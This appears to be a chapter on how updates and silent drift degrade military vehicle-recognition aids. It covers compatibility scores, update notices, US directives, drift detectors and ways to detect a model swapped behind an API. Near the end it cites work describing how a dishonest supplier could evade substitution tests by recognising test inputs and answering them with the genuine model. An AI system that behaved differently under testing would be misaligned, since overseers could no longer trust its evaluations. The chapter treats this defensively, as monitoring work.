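*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the program, which was 95 percent accurate, with one that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make wrong decisions about the patients for whom the advice used to be most reliable.

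The researchers tested this with online workers who decided whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin, which was right 80 percent of the time, recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept the recommendation, or they could get the correct answer but earn nothing for that object. Marvin's errors followed a pattern workers could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

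After 75 of the 150 objects, an update made Marvin 85 percent accurate. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors. Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had got right before. Because they had to learn a new pattern, they did worse than workers whose Marvin was never updated.

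The payments help explain this result. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would have earned an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update was worth only 15 cents to such a worker, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single new error. In a longer game, workers who learned the new pattern would eventually have earned more with the update than without it. For a drone operator, a wrong label can do far more harm relative to the benefit of a right one, but a version may also stay in use for thousands of labels.

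The same thing could happen with the vehicle aid. In the example below, an update raises its overall reliability from 90 to 93 percent but lowers its reliability on fuel trucks from 96 to 70 percent.

| Type of vehicle | Number per 1,000 | Errors by the old version | Errors by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 700 | 60 | 35 |
| Fuel trucks | 50 | 2 | 15 |
| Other trucks | 250 | 38 | 20 |
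| All vehicles | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |

Suppose an operator has learned to accept the aid's labels for fuel trucks and check all the others, and catches every error in the labels they check. The operator misses 2 errors per 1,000 vehicles with the old version and 15 with the new one, even though the new version makes 30 fewer errors in total.

An operator who kept only an overall count would see the aid improving. One who was told to watch fuel trucks would notice the problem quickly, because a fall from 96 to 70 percent provides about 0.38 nats of evidence per fuel truck. Starting from even odds, six fuel trucks are enough on average to reach odds of 10 to 1. That takes about 120 vehicles, or six days at 20 outcomes a day.

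Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, and then on 5,000, to predict whether convicts would reoffend, patients would die in hospital, or borrowers would default. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so the new versions got 24% to 60% of the previously correct answers wrong.

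These scores probably exaggerate what happens in a routine update, which rarely increases the training data 25-fold. The researchers also measured improvement by how well the classifiers ranked cases, and a classifier can get better at ranking without giving more correct answers. With a score of 0.40, the new classifier can be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5 percent of the time.

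A high compatibility score can also hide a serious problem. If the only new errors in the table are on 13 fuel trucks, the update still scores 98.6 percent. A supplier would have to calculate the score for each class to find the problem.

Suppliers can make updates more compatible by changing how they train them. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right:

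total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

Training minimizes the total, and a larger λ gives more weight to avoiding new errors. In tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced performance only a little, while a heavy one reduced performance more. Compatibility is useful in a recognition aid because operators have less to relearn after an update. But it isn't always desirable. If the enemy has started disguising its trucks as civilian ones, some of the operators' old expectations are wrong and need to change.

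### Whether people assume that a new version is better

An operator who hears about an update may reasonably expect an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people could recognise updates that made an agent perform worse. In the study, 280 people trained a simulated agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the computer then selected a new version that best matched their corrections.

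The researchers told people that an update could make the agent better or worse. One group received only a text notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

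The correct choice was the version that scored higher on average across 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, the group that saw the board with the greatest difference chose correctly 73 percent of the time. The group that saw the same board again chose correctly 42 percent of the time, so it kept the harmful update more often than it rejected it.

Solomon and colleagues attribute this partly to a tendency to assume that updates are improvements. Alternatively, people who kept the updates may have judged correctly what they saw on the board they had corrected. In the group that received only a notice, 74 percent of updates improved the agent on that board, but only 65 percent improved it across all boards, so some updates improved the agent on the familiar board but not overall. People had also made the corrections themselves, which could have made them more inclined to believe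 that the update had worked, whereas an operator has no such stake in a supplier's update.

These results don't show what people conclude from a notice alone, because the computer installed every update automatically for the group that received only a notice. That group finished with the worst agents (an average score of 8.1, against 9.8 for those who saw the greatest difference), but people who can't refuse harmful updates are bound to end up with more of them.

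Other research suggests that even a bare notice can affect trust. Solomon and colleagues cite work by Pareek and colleagues in which telling people that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after the model had failed. Such a notice is useful if the update has fixed the fault, but otherwise it encourages operators to rely on the aid again too soon. Solomon and colleagues also cite Wang and Yin, who found that when an update changes an AI's explanations, people change their view of how accurate and consistent the AI is.

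A notice might also help just by telling people that change is possible. Telling people this greatly improved their estimates in one version of Forsgren and colleagues' slider experiment. A notice saying "This version may be better or worse for your mission" would at least not encourage operators to assume that the new version is better.

### What to put in the notice

A notice could contain anything from a date to a training session. The table compares five possibilities, which a unit can combine.

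| Content | What it gives the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | A point from which to count errors | The operator still needs dozens of outcomes, or hundreds if few updates are harmful and the loss is small. |
| Overall accuracy | A new estimate from the first label | It depends on the mix of vehicles and can hide a class that got worse. |
| Changes by class | Which labels to check more carefully | Accurate figures for rare classes need many test images. |
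| Examples of changed labels | An idea of what the new errors look like | A few striking examples may make an error seem more common than it is. |
| Supervised practice | Direct experience, with feedback on every label | It takes time, and the images may not match the operator's terrain. |

In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, carefully chosen examples helped people more than random ones did. But even on the board with the greatest difference, people misjudged more than a quarter of the harmful updates. One board can't show how an agent will do on the other 17. If a supplier showed operators a single disguised truck that the new version recognises and the old one missed, the operators might conclude that the new version was better at recognising trucks in general. The supplier should therefore show examples of new errors as well as corrected ones, and state how often each kind occurs.

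The case for class-by-class figures rests on the arithmetic above, not on an experiment. In the fuel-truck example, operators given only the overall figure would correctly conclude that the aid had improved, but this would encourage them to keep accepting fuel-truck labels. A useful notice might read: "New version June 1. About 3 in 10 fuel-truck labels are now wrong, up from 1 in 25. Check every fuel truck." An operator could follow it without knowing anything about the new model.

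The supplier has to test enough fuel trucks to measure accuracy on them. In a test on 1,000 vehicles with the usual mix, only 50 would be fuel trucks, and a measured accuracy of 70 percent could be off by 13 points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a fall from 96 percent, but a fall of five points could easily go unnoticed. Measuring an accuracy of 90 percent to within five points takes about 140 fuel trucks, so the supplier would have to find more images of them.

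Practice on recorded images can give operators weeks of field experience in minutes. At ten seconds per image, an operator can review 30 fuel trucks in five minutes and see the right answer after each one. The old version would get about one of the 30 wrong, and the new version would get about nine wrong. In the field, an operator who learns 20 outcomes a day would see about one fuel truck a day, so seeing 30 would take a month. Li and Steyvers' experiment suggests that short sessions with immediate feedback can work, though unlearning an old habit may take longer.

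A practice session with many fuel trucks makes them seem more common than they are. The instructor should tell operators the usual mix, or they may conclude that the whole aid has become unreliable.

### Which changes to announce

A unit that receives every technical detail may stop reading notices, while one that receives none has to discover harmful updates for itself. Ferrario and Hatherley reject both extremes and propose that a supplier announce an update when it changes the system's behaviour by more than a set amount. Their rule is

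announce if Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*tᵢ*)) > ε,

where **m** is a list of measurements such as accuracy on each class, *t*₀ is the date when the system entered service, *tᵢ* is the date of the update, Δ is the difference between the two lists, and ε is the threshold.

The choice of measurements can determine whether a supplier announces an update. If Δ is the sum of the changes in accuracy for the three types of vehicle in the table, regardless of direction, it is about 37 percentage points, mostly from fuel trucks. If Δ is the change in overall accuracy, it is 3 points. With a threshold of 10, the supplier would announce the update only if it used the first measure.

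The rule can also miss large changes because it compares each version with the first one. Suppose accuracy on fuel trucks was 88 percent when the aid entered service, rose to 96 percent with the March version, and fell to 80 percent with the June version. With a threshold of 10 points, neither update requires a notice, since both versions are within 8 points of the original. But operators used to the March version face a 16-point drop. Comparing each update with the version operators have been using would solve this.

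Ferrario and Hatherley show what a notice might contain, using the example of a program that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After a scanner upgrade, the developer retrains the program. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner on the screen where doctors make the decision, giving the date and the affected group, with a summary of the changes one click away. Managers and auditors would get fuller records.

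They also want users to acknowledge notices, so that investigators can later establish who knew about a change. In their example, a doctor who has not heard about an update sends a patient to the wrong kind of care four days after it. The supplier can prove that the program met its standards and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change. An acknowledgement would show that, though clicking a button doesn't prove that a busy operator has understood the message.

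The rule applies when a supplier releases an update, so it would not produce a notice for a slow decline like case B, in which the software stays the same. Someone would need to measure reliability between updates and send an alert.

Commercial practice is much less developed than this proposal. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to AI models. Eight published a changelog, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four of them (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in how existing versions behaved, and two flagged changes relevant to safety. One researcher scored the companies and a second checked the evidence. The scores are based only on public information, so a military customer might learn more through its contract.

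None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in its safety tests. All used dated or numbered versions, but customers have to trust that the version name matches the model. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, offers a stronger check by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a different model would have a different code. A recognition aid could display such a code, and before a mission the crew could compare it with the one in the notice.

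The code would need to cover more than the model itself. Abraham and Bucknall found that models with the same name could behave differently depending on who hosted them, because hosts added their own content filters or stored the weights with less precision to save computing power. A supplier might similarly compress a recognition model to fit a drone's small processor, so tests of the full model may not apply to the compressed version in the field.

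One proposal sets three triggers for action after a change. A large change in a model's capabilities would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable shift in its behaviour on a fixed set of tests would require new documentation. Any change to a component, such as a filter, would require a log entry within a set time. Maintenance staff can use the log to trace a fault, but Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold would serve operators better, because most log entries won't affect how operators should treat a label.

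### What US military rules require

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. An aid on an unarmed surveillance drone may therefore fall outside the directive, even if its labels later influence a decision to strike.

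For weapons within its scope, the directive requires the armed services to test "any changes to the system" after initial operational testing. That includes a new version of a classifier, even if the supplier considers the change unimportant. The testing must be rigorous and realistic, but a test that meets that standard can still miss a fault in a rare class if it includes too few examples of it.

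Some changes also require approval from senior officials. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Officials must approve the modified weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, are exempt. So an update to an aid that only advises a human operator would need testing but generally not senior approval.

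The directive also addresses drift, at least in part, by requiring the services and the Pentagon's testing officials to provide for monitoring that identifies when changes in a system's design or operating environment call for more testing. A move from summer to snow would count as a change of environment, and new enemy camouflage arguably would too. But the monitoring paragraphs don't specify how often to check or how large a loss of accuracy should prompt a new test. Because their purpose is to prevent unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised people, a rise in misses might not seem urgent.

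The directive requires operator training for each system and an interface with "transparent feedback on system status". A version number and a warning about fuel trucks would fit that phrase, but it could also mean only whether a function is on or off. A unit that wants its operators to hear about every important update should require this in its own procedures and in the supplier's contract.

These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In late July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for clearer definitions. The deadline passed in early September, and news coverage up to early December showed no revised text. An annual review could help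 the directive keep up with technology, but a classifier updated monthly would change about twelve times between reviews.

The Pentagon has moved to speed up approvals for weapons that defend against drones. A memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on September 28 bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. On November 10, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy, so the wording may have changed.

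The rule saves time when nothing important has changed, but officials may not know whether an update is material until somebody has tested it. An official who saw only the rise in overall accuracy would think an update like the one in the table was harmless. Results for each class would show that the update created a new risk, so a supplier should provide them before anyone decides to skip a review.

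Another Pentagon instruction, in force since September 8, requires software teams to record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that these records are meant to help assess risks and trace AI-generated components. They could help investigators find the source of a fault, but they cover developers' tools. A drone crew needs to know which version of the recognition aid it is using and which labels have become less reliable.

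## Monitoring for silent drift by statistical means

Drift has no release date, so nobody can warn the operators until it is detected. A monitor, a program that repeatedly tests the aid or its results, can detect drift by keeping an exact record of past performance, which people lack.

### What to measure

What a monitor can detect depends on the data it receives. The table shows how three kinds of monitor would respond to four events.

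| Event | Stored test images | Freshly verified labels | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a worse model | Alarm the same day | Alarm after days or weeks | Probably an early alarm |
| Snow lowers the aid's accuracy | No alarm | Alarm after days or weeks | Probably an early alarm |
| The enemy starts to carry troops in white vans | No alarm | Alarm, if somebody looks inside the vans | No alarm |
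| Dusk lowers the scores but not the accuracy | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

The quickest way to detect a change in the aid is to run it on the same stored images every morning and compare its labels with the previous day's. If an unchanged aid always gives the same image the same label, any difference means that the aid has changed. An update that cuts reliability from 90 to 80 percent must change at least one label in ten, so the chance that 50 randomly chosen images would all keep their old labels is at most about 1 in 200. Someone has to establish the right answers only once, when the unit assembles the set.

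Stored images can't reveal changes that happened after they were taken, such as snow that fell since last summer's pictures. They also bypass the camera, so they don't reveal dust on the lens, though a crew could test the camera by filming a marked board before each flight.

Freshly verified labels reveal both kinds of change because they come from the current software working on current scenes, but they take the most labour to produce and arrive late.

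A monitor can track confidence scores without checking whether the labels are correct. It can store 1,000 scores from a period when the aid worked well and compare them with the latest 1,000. For each possible score, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test calculates the share of each set that falls below it, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If the scores are independent, a gap of 8.7 percentage points or more will occur by chance in about one comparison per 1,000. The test can detect a change in the scores, but not whether the labels have got worse. If the aid wrongly labels white vans as civilian with the same confidence as before, the scores won't change.

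### A drift detector step by step

CUSUM needs the old and new error rates in advance. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, describe it as a window of recent outcomes that grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change:

1. Add the latest outcome to the window, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label.
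2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, in every possible place.
3. For each split, compare the error rates of the two parts.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, report a change and drop the older part.

The threshold depends on how many outcomes each part contains:

ε = √[½ (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) ln(4*n*/δ)]

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of older and newer outcomes, *n* is their total, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step. (Bifet and Gavaldà print a threshold that is smaller by a factor of √2, but the bound they use supports only the larger one.) After a report, the unit can estimate the aid's new reliability from the outcomes left in the window and pass the estimate on to operators.

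This flexibility makes ADWIN slow to detect small changes. Suppose the window holds 1,000 outcomes with 10 percent errors, δ is 1 in 1,000, and the error rate rises to 20 percent. ADWIN then needs about 6,000 new outcomes to detect the change, or ten months at 20 a day, while CUSUM needs 156. With 5,000 older outcomes to compare against, ADWIN needs about 1,000 new ones. If the error rate rises to 50 percent instead, 50 new outcomes are enough even with only 1,000 older ones.

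The formula is so cautious because it has to hold for any outcomes between 0 and 1, including ones that vary much more than those of an aid that is right 90 percent of the time. Widely used software versions lower the threshold when outcomes vary little, so they detect changes sooner.

### How well detectors work in practice

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, either abruptly or gradually. They repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. In one kind, they changed the correct label for every case in one class. In another, they swapped the input measurements, as if someone had mixed up a sensor's cables.

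The table shows five of the detectors. Recall is roughly the share of changes detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. ADWIN, SEED, CUSUM and GMA (which keeps a moving average) monitor the classifier's errors. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs.

| Detector | Changed labels, abrupt: recall | Changed labels, gradual: recall | Changed labels, gradual: precision | Swapped inputs, abrupt: recall |
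|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% | 93% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% | 55% |
| CUSUM | 18% | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| GMA | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| ABCD(X) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

ABCD(X) detected 96 percent of the abrupt swaps of inputs but none of the changes in labels, as expected from the white-van example. When the researchers abruptly removed all cases with high values of one input, however, it detected only 1 percent of the changes. GMA detected every change, but only because it raised so many alarms that more than nine in ten were false.

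In theory, CUSUM is the fastest possible detector when error rates are known. Its poor results are consistent with this, because Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings on six of the data sets and tested it on the seventh, instead of using known error rates. A unit that knows its aid's normal error rate and decides how large a loss matters can choose much better settings for CUSUM.

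Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual, although they had twice as long to detect it. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 500 to 2,500 cases after an abrupt change, depending on the data set. For a gradual change, this limit was counted from the end of the change. On three artificial data streams, most detectors did better with gradual changes, so the difficulty depends on the data as well as the pace of change.

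The low precision partly reflects the design, because each run contained one real change after thousands or tens of thousands of cases without one. The benchmark also gave every detector the right answer to every case immediately. A unit that verifies 20 labels a day would need four months to reach 2,500 outcomes.

A drift detector's results with one classifier may not apply to another. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran a detector called DDM on the same gradually changing data with different classifiers. It averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with one classifier and about 1,400 with another.

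Their full comparison tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 data sets. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM and a relative of CUSUM called Page-Hinkley raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also found no clear winner among six window-based detectors. A unit therefore has to test a detector on records from its own aid before relying on that detector.

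### How many labels to verify

The simplest audit is to check the same number of randomly chosen labels every day. With 20 labels a day, CUSUM takes about eight days to detect case A, the overnight drop from 90 to 80 percent, if the unit accepts one false alarm every 50 days. That figure comes from the first-order formula, which the table also uses for other choices. The closer estimate would give shorter delays, about three days instead of eight in this example.

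| Labels verified per day | One false alarm every 10 days | One every 50 days | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.4 days | 4.3 days | 5.4 days |
| 20 | 6.0 days | 7.8 days | 10.0 days |
| 10 | 10.4 days | 14.0 days | 18.5 days |

Halving the sample nearly doubles the delay. At 20 labels a day, tolerating five times as many false alarms, one every 10 days instead of every 50, shortens the delay by less than two days. A unit that wants faster detection should therefore verify more labels before accepting more false alarms.

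A smaller sample delays detection less when the decline is gradual. The decline in case B lasts 25 days, and with 20 verified labels a day, the monitor detects it after about 24. With 10 labels a day, detection takes only about 30 days, because the decline gets easier to detect as it continues.

The vehicles to verify have to come from all those the aid has labelled, because checking only the ones it flags can hide a rise in misses. But if fuel trucks make up 5 percent of traffic, a random sample of 20 includes only about one. A unit could instead verify 10 fuel trucks and 10 other vehicles, and weight the results by how common each type is. For example, 3 errors on the fuel trucks and 1 on the other vehicles would mean an overall error rate of 11 percent (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10), compared with an unweighted rate of 20 percent (4 in 20).

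The person who verifies an image should record their own answer before seeing the aid's label, which might otherwise influence it.

If the confidence scores shift, the unit could check 60 labels a day instead of 20 until it knows whether accuracy has changed. It still needs to check 20 a day when the scores are stable, because accuracy can change without affecting them.

### Who should receive the alert

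Suppose a loss as large as the one in case A happens once a year, and the monitor raises a false alarm every 50 days. About one alert in eight would be real. If every operator received every alert, they would learn from experience that most are false. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms undermine trust in a detection system, but their benchmark involved no users, so it doesn't show how much less people would respond.

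It's safer to send alerts first to an analyst, who verifies another 100 labels. If reliability really has fallen to 80 percent, those labels will typically raise the odds of a real loss from about 1:7 to about 12:1. The analyst can then tell operators which labels to check. Verifying 100 labels takes five days at the usual rate, so the unit should have extra staff ready to do it in one. Accepting only one false alarm a year would also help. About half of the alerts would then be real, and detection would take only two days longer.

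Operators could instead watch the monitor's output themselves. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested such a display with 246 people who chatted with a language model. The researchers calculated scores for six traits, such as empathy and toxicity, from the model's internal activity before each reply.

Each participant first had a ten-minute chat without a display. In a second chat, 81 people again had no display, and 85 saw a chart of the model's trait scores from before the conversation. The other 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, showed each trait's history, and marked the largest shift with a pulsing cue. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly the model had shown each trait.

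People with either display gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the model's average scores than people without one. Ratings from people with the changing display were closer than those from people with the fixed one by a similar amount. People without a display became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour, although their ratings were no more accurate.

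At least one participant saw the display but disregarded it, writing that they could judge from the text whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. They gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score had been negative on every turn and the display had flagged a sharp fall. Karny and colleagues describe this as a single case and don't estimate how many other participants disregarded the display.

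However, that participant may have been right. The chatbot's replies did read as supportive, and the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the same scores that the display showed, so anyone who trusted the display would have seemed more accurate. They reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, not copy a single reading, but the changing display also kept a history of every turn. The experiment therefore shows that a display can bring people's opinions closer to a monitor's readings, which is useful only if the readings are right.

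It also can't separate the effects of the pulsing cues and the chart, because people always saw them together. Someone operating a recognition aid has less attention to spare than someone chatting, so a continuous display may suit maintenance staff better than operators.

### Detecting a replaced model from outside

A unit that uses a model on a supplier's server can't inspect the software, but it can send the model stored inputs and compare the answers with earlier ones. A language model may answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed. Researchers have recently found cheap ways to tell this variation from a real change.

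One method uses log probabilities, which some services return to show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x" ten times, asking for one token in reply each time. Later they send it ten more times and measure how far the average log probabilities have moved. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, they conclude that the model has changed.

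They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. A changed model produced a larger difference than an unchanged one 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent and 67 percent for two earlier methods. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $332 and $146 for those methods. They also checked 189 commercial services every hour for over four months and found the equivalent of 2.2 likely changes per service per year at the host Fireworks and 0.8 at the host Chutes. These include changes to hardware and supporting software, and some may have had no noticeable effect on users.

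*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a language model using only the words of its replies. Only 23 percent of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, also return log probabilities. The method uses inputs where the model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can then tip it towards one of them. To find these inputs, the team sends random ones three times each at the setting with the least randomness and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only replies.

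The same idea could improve a recognition aid's stored test images. An image that scores just above the threshold for "military" is more likely to get a different label after a small change to the model than one that scores 0.99. A unit could use many such images to detect that the model has changed, and a separate random set to measure whether it has got worse.

Other methods try to detect when a supplier has substituted a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged models, although 16 tests are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17 percent. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for suppliers who send only some requests to a substitute. Partial substitution adds a few answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model,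 whereas legitimate changes of settings tend to shift all the answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest supplier could evade such tests by recognising the test questions and answering them with the genuine model, or by mixing the outputs of two models to hide the difference. A unit can make its tests harder to recognise by sending its stored images at random times among ordinary ones. It may also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model suppliers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation, so a military customer should write a right to test into its contract.

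### Limits in military use

All of these methods work better with more data than a military unit may have. A crew that confirms two outcomes a shift can't run an audit of 20 a day, and patrols won't take risks just to collect random samples. The unit could have a second analyst review recorded images instead, but this analyst may not recognise camouflage and can't see inside a van.

Secrecy and poor connections cause fewer problems if the monitor runs close to the aid. CUSUM needs to store only one number, and ADWIN compresses its window, so its memory use grows only logarithmically with the window's length. When it has a connection, a drone unit could send headquarters a short message such as "version 3.2, 20 checked, 4 wrong" and keep the images itself. Headquarters could then add up the counts from all units with the same version. The counts may also need to be secret, because an enemy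 who learned that the aid often misses fuel trucks would know what to disguise.

An enemy who deliberately changes behaviour is the hardest problem for a monitor. Snow affects vehicles regardless of their importance, but an enemy can save its best disguise for the few that matter. Suppose one vehicle in 100 is a disguised truck that the aid always mislabels, while the aid still labels 90 percent of the rest correctly. Overall reliability falls only to 89.1 percent, and CUSUM would need about two years to detect the drop at 20 verified labels a day. Counting each type separately wouldn't help if the disguise also fooled the verifiers. An enemy could also use decoys to cause a burst of errors, so that the unit stops using an aid that still works well on real vehicles.

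### What operators still contribute

One operator who sees soldiers climb out of a supposed bread van may give the unit more useful information than two years of counting. The analyst learns what has changed as well as that something has, and can immediately search recorded video for similar vans.

Operators can also notice errors that nobody has thought to measure. An aid might start drawing its marker beside a vehicle instead of around it, while the label stays correct. It might also skip every second truck in a convoy but label the rest correctly, so an audit of its labels wouldn't reveal the error. Users of Claude, for example, reported problems that Anthropic's tests had missed.

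Operators may also recognise when a monitor's reading is out of date. In Karny and colleagues' experiment, one participant had the fixed chart, which showed a mildly empathetic model, but found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated it accordingly. The model's later scores agreed with that rating. Another participant relied on the same chart and misjudged the model's honesty. Two cases can't show which response is more common.

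A monitor and its operators can therefore divide the work. The monitor counts errors, compares them with past counts and raises an alert when the total has changed. Operators report anything strange, with the time and the image, even if they have seen it only once and can't say whether the aid has got worse. An analyst looks for more examples and, if any exist, adds that kind of error to the monitor's counts. After the report about the bread van, for example, the unit could check ten vans a day for a month to find out how many carry troops.
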